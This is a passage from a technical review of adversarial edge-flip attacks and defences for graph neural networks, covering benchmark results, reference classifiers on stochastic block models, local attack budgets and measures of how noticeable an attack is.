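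Attackers also had to choose different edges for each defence. Links to high-degree nodes were particularly effective against SVD-GCN, whereas deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median model. A filter can discard a suspicious edge but can't restore a deleted one, and removing a neighbour on one side of a median shifts it as much as adding one on the other side. The rule that insertions do more harm than deletions therefore applies to ordinary models, and defences built on it make deletions more attractive to attackers.

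Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that attacks transferred from another model matter for security, but argue that anyone proposing a defence should have to show that it withstands an informed attacker. In Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, by contrast, neither side knows the other's method.

### Low error rates against uninformed attackers

GNNGuard was the best defence in that benchmark on the three homophilic citation graphs. With one flip per target, it misclassified an average of 5.01% of targets when the attack came after training and 5.92% when it came before. An undefended GCN misclassified around 30% under the stronger attacks. GRAND consistently came second and was one of the two defences that kept some advantage in the adaptive tests.

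These figures are consistent with the earlier results, since the benchmark's main tests used edges chosen on a separate, undefended surrogate. The adaptive version of PR-BCD differed only marginally from the fixed-surrogate one, which may reflect a limitation of the attack. If its gradients pass through a similarity threshold, it has the same problem that Mujkanovic and colleagues solved by switching the filter off.

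A low error rate under attack can be misleading. On the heterophilic Chameleon graph, GNNGuard removed every edge, and its misclassification rate was zero under all seven attacks. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so a model that ignores edges always has a rate of zero, however poor its accuracy. The area measure used by Mujkanovic and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each model with one that ignores edges.

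The same caution applies to the benchmark's averages for defended models. With one to five flips, misclassification rose from 16% to 23% on the heterophilic graphs and from 20% to 41% on the homophilic ones. Although Ngo and colleagues suggest that heterophilic graphs are more resistant to attack, one flip made an undefended GCN misclassify 70% of its targets on Squirrel, so the graph itself offers little protection. RUNG, a defence that also uses robust aggregation, reduced that rate to about 2%. When RUNG was trained on the changed graph, its error rate on Squirrel was between 6% and 21%, depending on the attack.

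The results of the naive baseline L¹D-RND are another reason to doubt how much these tests measure. It selects nodes by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate. Against undefended models on the citation graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks. Against defended models, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 combinations of graph, defended model and budget without retraining, and in 18 of 45 with retraining.

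L¹D-RND's lead was often small. Against GNNGuard on PubMed, with one edge flip and no retraining, it made the model misclassify 6.5% of targets, compared with 2.5% to 4.3% for the other six attacks, but its rate varied by almost five percentage points between runs. On Cora it was the weakest of the seven, at 6.3%.

One explanation is that the stronger attacks pick the most harmful nodes they can find, which are also the easiest for a similarity filter to catch. L¹D-RND has no gradients or surrogate to find such nodes, so more of its changes may get past the filter. Ngo and colleagues take its success as a reason to question the gains claimed for newer attacks. Its success also weakens the evidence for the defences, because attacks that do no better than a naive baseline are a poor test of what an informed attacker could do.

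## Whether a few edge changes leave the correct label unchanged

The results so far mostly count a changed prediction as an error. That rests on an argument carried over from image classification:

1. An adversarial example is a changed input whose correct label is still the original one.
2. Flipping a few edges leaves the correct labels as they were.
3. So if a few flips change a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong.

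Premise 1 is a definition. Premise 2 is an assumption that nobody can check by looking at the graph.

If a paper in the Cora citation graph has two neighbours, both on its own topic, an attacker can use four edge flips to delete both links and connect it to two papers on another topic. Four flips amount to less than 0.1% of Cora's edges and are exactly the budget of degree plus two that Nettack allows for this paper. Someone who knew only the paper's links would now assign it the other topic, so a model that did the same would be making a reasonable guess.

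### A reference classifier

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) made it possible to test whether a few edge flips leave the correct label unchanged. They added a second classifier, the *reference classifier*, whose prediction stands in for the correct label. If it gives the target the same class before and after the flips, they treat the label as unchanged.

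Their definitions apply only where the model and the reference agree on the original graph, since any other case is an ordinary mistake. With two classes, four things can then happen:

| Reference after the flips | Model after the flips | Name |
|---|---|---|
| same class | same class | robust prediction |
| same class | other class | adversarial example |
| other class | same class | over-robust example |
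| other class | other class | the model follows the label |

A conventional evaluation counts the last row as a successful attack and the over-robust case as a successful defence. The distinction is useful for assessing, for example, a model that gives every node the same class. Its prediction never changes, so it has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever the reference changes a node's class.

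### Graphs with a known recipe

Nobody has a reference classifier for Cora, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a *contextual stochastic block model* (CSBM). It builds a graph one node at a time:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the node's class.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on that class's average.
3. Link it to each earlier node with probability $p$ if their classes match and $q$ if they differ.

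Each graph has 1,000 nodes, and two nodes are linked with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.15\%$ if they don't. A node then has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, almost the same as in Cora. Because the process that generates the graphs is known, so is the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on average of any classifier. It picks the more probable class given the target node's features, its links and the labels of the other nodes.

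The effect of an edge on this classifier is easy to work out. A link to a node of class 1 is about four times as likely if the target also belongs to class 1, so it multiplies the odds of class 1 by

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 4.2.$$

Two neighbours from the target's own class give odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of that class. Two edge flips, either deleting both neighbours' edges or adding edges to two nodes of the other class, bring the odds back to even, and the more likely class then depends on the target's features. A third flip makes the other class about four times as likely as the target's own.

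Gosch and colleagues prove that deleting same-class edges and adding different-class edges changes the reference classifier's label with the fewest edge changes, and that all such changes count equally. In their model, an added edge's effect on the correct label depends only on the class of the node it links to, whereas its effect on a GCN depends heavily on which node the attacker chooses.

### How often common budgets change the label

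The strength of the features depends on $K$, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. An average node's features multiply the odds of its own class by $e^{K^2/2}$, which has the same effect as about a third of an edge at $K=1$ and almost nine edges at $K=5$. For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs, added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time, and linked every test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed. The last five columns give the percentage of test nodes whose class changed according to the reference.

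| $K$ | Best accuracy without edges | Best accuracy with edges | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | Degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
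| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

A budget of degree plus two often fails to preserve the correct label because the added neighbours always outnumber the original ones by two, and only unusually strong features can keep the label unchanged. The result doesn't depend much on how the attacker chooses edges. When Nettack used the same budget against a model that ignores edges, the label changed for 90% of targets at $K=1$.

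The number of edge flips needed to change the label grows linearly with the target's degree. When the edges matter ($K\le 3$), the average for nodes of a given degree rarely exceeds that degree. For the many nodes with one to three neighbours, that means one to three flips on average.

These figures cast doubt on results from larger budgets, above all when an attack keeps flipping edges after the prediction has already changed. Smaller budgets are less of a concern. Chen, Li and colleagues found that a single insertion could change a GCN's prediction for 80% of Cora's nodes, while in the block model one flip changes the correct label for about 10% of nodes when the features are weak. If Cora is at all like the block model, most one-flip attacks on a GCN cause real errors. MiBTack's average of 1.3 flips per target also seems unlikely to change many correct labels.

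### Robustness beyond the label change

Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a model's robustness is misplaced. For each target node, they divided the number of edge flips the model withstood by the node's degree. They then repeated the calculation, counting only flips made before the reference's prediction changed. Over-robustness is the share of the first measure that is missing from the second. If a model keeps its prediction through four flips but the correct label changes after two, half of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

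One attack links the target to the different-class nodes whose features are closest to its own. This changes the correct label as fast as any other attack, but a GCN's prediction barely changes because the new neighbours have similar features to the old ones. The table gives the over-robustness in percent at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

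| Model | Accuracy | Most similar nodes | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | – |
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Graph attention network | 77.6 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| Graph attention network with label propagation | 86.7 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 | – |

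The network that ignores edges never changes its prediction, so its over-robustness is the highest measurable for attacks that don't depend on the model. Under the similar-node attack, the GCN's over-robustness is not far below that maximum. GR-BCD uses the model's own gradients and changes most of the GCN's predictions before the label changes, which leaves little over-robustness. The GCN's over-robustness falls as the features get stronger. At $K=2$ it is 14.1% for the similar-node attack and 0.8% for Nettack.

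So the same model is too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others, which can affect how models rank by robustness. Under strong attacks, the usual ranking agreed with the corrected one. Under an attack that adds random edges between nodes of different classes, label propagation appeared to be the least robust method, but after correction it was the most robust for $K\le 0.5$.

Whether the label changes also matters for robustness certificates. At $K=1$, a model that kept its prediction under every set of three edge flips would be wrong, by the reference's standard, on 47% of the attacked nodes.

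Gosch and colleagues prove that a model can be robust in their sense without losing accuracy. For a newly added node, the Bayes classifier has the lowest error and has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. They leave open whether ordinary graph neural networks can represent it. Having neither kind of example does not guarantee accuracy. Both definitions require a correct prediction to start with, so a model that always contradicts the reference classifier has neither kind.

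### What label propagation changes

Label propagation, an older method that uses no features, spreads known labels along the edges. It repeatedly computes

$$F^{t} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $F^t$ holds a score for each node and class, $Y$ holds the known labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbours get. To combine it with a GCN, Gosch and colleagues put the GCN's predicted probabilities into the rows of $Y$ for nodes without a known label.

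Adding label propagation helps because a GCN uses a neighbour's features but not its label. If someone takes over an ordinary account and links it to accounts of another class with similar profiles, the features don't reveal the change to the GCN, but label propagation uses those accounts' known classes. In the block model, the combination reduced over-robustness and often improved robustness to real adversarial examples, as long as the edges were useful for predicting the class.

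### Limits of the block-model evidence

When classifying the target node, the reference classifier uses the labels of every other node in the graph, while a plain GCN does not. Part of the measured over-robustness therefore comes from this missing information, which the GCN could not have made up for by treating edges differently.

Every target node also joins a fully labelled graph after training. The experiments therefore test evasion attacks on new nodes, and provide little evidence about poisoning or about the usual benchmark settings, such as Cora with about 95% of its labels missing. With 20 labels per class, label propagation on its own had 13% accuracy on Cora, no better than guessing.

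The block model has two classes and no hubs. Gosch and colleagues repeated the tests on a model that produces hubs by making new nodes more likely to link to well-connected ones. They found similar over-robustness, and Nettack's test on the degree distribution made almost no difference to it.

On real graphs they could only look for the same pattern, by linking each target to similar-looking nodes of one wrong class until a GCN changed its prediction. On four citation graphs with few labels, nodes with a single neighbour withstood more than 40 insertions on average when the wrong class was the hardest one to reach. Adding label propagation on top of the GCN lowered that number without lowering accuracy. They conjecture that the most robust predictions are over-robust, which seems likely for a paper with one genuine link and 40 adversarial ones. But the experiment can't confirm this without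 a reference classifier, and picking the hardest class makes the numbers as large as possible.

### Local budgets and what they cost

If the label tends to change after about as many edge flips as the target has neighbours, a natural fix is to set the budget in proportion to the target's degree. A budget equal to the degree is too large, since it changed the label for 55% of nodes at $K=1$. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses half the degree, rounded down (a quarter on ogbn-arxiv).

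"Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks: Pitfalls, Solutions, and New Directions" (Gosch et al., 2023) examines attacks on many nodes at once, which until then had only a global budget, with no limit on the changes at each node. On Cora-ML, it gives 5% of the edges as 798 changes, although the average node has 5.7 neighbours. (The 798 seems to count every edge twice, but 399 is still far more than 5.7.) In its experiments with PR-BCD, an attack that searches random blocks of edges, most of the nodes that became misclassified had received more edge changes than they had neighbours.

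Their own attack, LR-BCD, adds the local limit to PR-BCD's global one and was the first attack on many nodes to respect both. The next table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent on test nodes that were absent during training, when the attacker may change 10% or 25% of the edges attached to them.

| Graph | No attack | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9 | 60.8 | 59.1 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
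| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |

The local limit reduces the damage by 2 to 6 percentage points with the smaller budget and by 4 to 14 with the larger one, because more nodes reach their limit. With the local limit and a 10% budget, the GCN still loses about 20 points on every graph, so rewired neighbourhoods don't explain most of the damage.

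The limit makes this more impressive because it also restricts the use of poorly connected papers. Each flip counts against both of its endpoints, and a paper's allowance is half its number of links, rounded down. The attacker therefore can't target a paper with one link or connect it to another paper, and can use a paper with two or three links only once. Attackers usually prefer papers with one or two links as neighbours when attacking a GCN. A real attacker would have no reason to spare them, so the limit probably understates the risk to poorly connected nodes. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same, since even a single flip sometimes changes it in the block model.

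The choice of limit also affects defences. In adversarial training, the model trains on graphs altered by an attack, so it learns to resist that attack. If the alterations change the correct label, the model learns to discard useful evidence. Gosch and colleagues found that a flexible model trained this way without local limits learned to almost ignore the edges, while the same model trained with local limits kept using them. On Citeseer, the model trained with local limits had 73.7% accuracy on the clean graph and 70.1% after LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges, compared with 72.0% and 45.3% for an ordinary GCN.

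### Preserving homophily

A different repair asks the attacker to keep neighbours similar. In their work on injected nodes, Chen and colleagues measured a node's homophily as

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\Big),$$

the cosine similarity between its own features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Injection attacks produced a group of nodes with values far below any in the original graph, which a filter could easily remove. A hard limit on $h_u$ would have ruled out every injected edge, so they added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity instead.

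This homophily constraint limits edge flips much less. In the same measurements, homophily shifted only slightly when the attacker rewired existing nodes. An attacker can also satisfy the constraint on purpose. The attack in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) penalises loss of homophily. The penalty cut that loss to 40% of its earlier size and weakened the attack only slightly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), larger budgets raised the measured homophily for most of the attacked models.

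Similar features don't imply an unchanged label either. The similar-node attack in the block model keeps $h_u$ nearly constant if the graph is large enough to contain suitable nodes, yet it changes the correct class with as few edge changes as any attack.

Recent work still treats homophily as a safeguard. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes an attack on both edges and text. It proves that the graph's overall homophily changes little because the attacker changes few edges and little text, and calls this a formal guarantee of stealth. But replacing one node's entire neighbourhood hardly moves a graph-wide average, so the bound adds little beyond the fact that the budget is small relative to the graph.

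Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, used the reference classifier itself as a test. Their attack first looks for a change in a node's hidden representation that fools the rest of the network. It allows only mixtures of representations from the same class, on the assumption that these share what defines the class. It then searches for edge flips that produce the new representation. On block-model graphs with $K=0.5$, the results were:

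| Attack | GCN accuracy | Nodes the reference still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

The older attacks changed the reference label for 9% to 15% of nodes. The GCN newly misclassified about as many nodes, though not necessarily the same ones. AHSG changed the reference label for about 2% of nodes and did slightly more damage, so preserving most labels did not weaken the attack in this test.

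### Unnoticeable to whom

If nobody looks at the graph, "unnoticeable" has to be defined by some procedure that could detect the changes. For poisoning, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) argues that the usual comparison of the graph before and after the attack makes no sense, because a defender who has the original graph can train on it, and a defender without it has nothing to compare the attacked graph with.

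Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested four statistical checks: two on degrees, one on homophily and one on clustering (how often a node's neighbours link to each other). They ran PGD on Cora to collect four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed, then added the ones that kept a check's score lowest. The scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack became at most two percentage points less effective. None of the checks reached statistical significance until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges.

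Jo and colleagues' replacement trains a model to score how likely each edge is to come from an attack. The worse an attack's edges score compared with the original ones, the more noticeable the attack is. The model separated attack edges from original ones better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons, and it can also clean a graph before training. This is a more realistic defender, but it measures how suspicious edges look, while the reference classifier is used to judge whether the correct label has changed. A strange-looking citation can leave a paper's topic unchanged, and an ordinary-looking one can change which topic the evidence favors. Jo and colleagues say that extending the reference-classifier analysis to real graphs is "non-trivial".

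### Labels that don't depend on edges

The block model samples each node's class before its edges, so flipping an edge never changes the sampled class. It can only change which class is most likely given the data, and this is what Gosch and colleagues call a change of label.

In many applications, a node's true label can differ from the label the reference classifier assigns after the edges change. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks if somebody forges its citations, and a fraudster who links to honest accounts is still a fraudster. Premise 2 then holds for any budget, and every changed prediction is an error for the person who relies on it. But past a certain number of edge flips, the reference classifier shows that no model with the same information could have done better on average. Reducing the errors then requires better information about the node, or about which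 edges to trust, rather than a more robust model.

In other cases the edges do help determine the label, as with community membership in a social network. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applies this view even to citations. In its example from Citeseer, a paper on quantum computing has the label "Physics" until computer scientists start citing it, after which a GCN labels it "Computer Science". In the attack literature, this would count as a successful edge insertion attack, but the 2024 paper treats it as a change in the true label. But the new label came from the GCN, so the example gives no independent evidence that the topic of the quantum computing paper changed.
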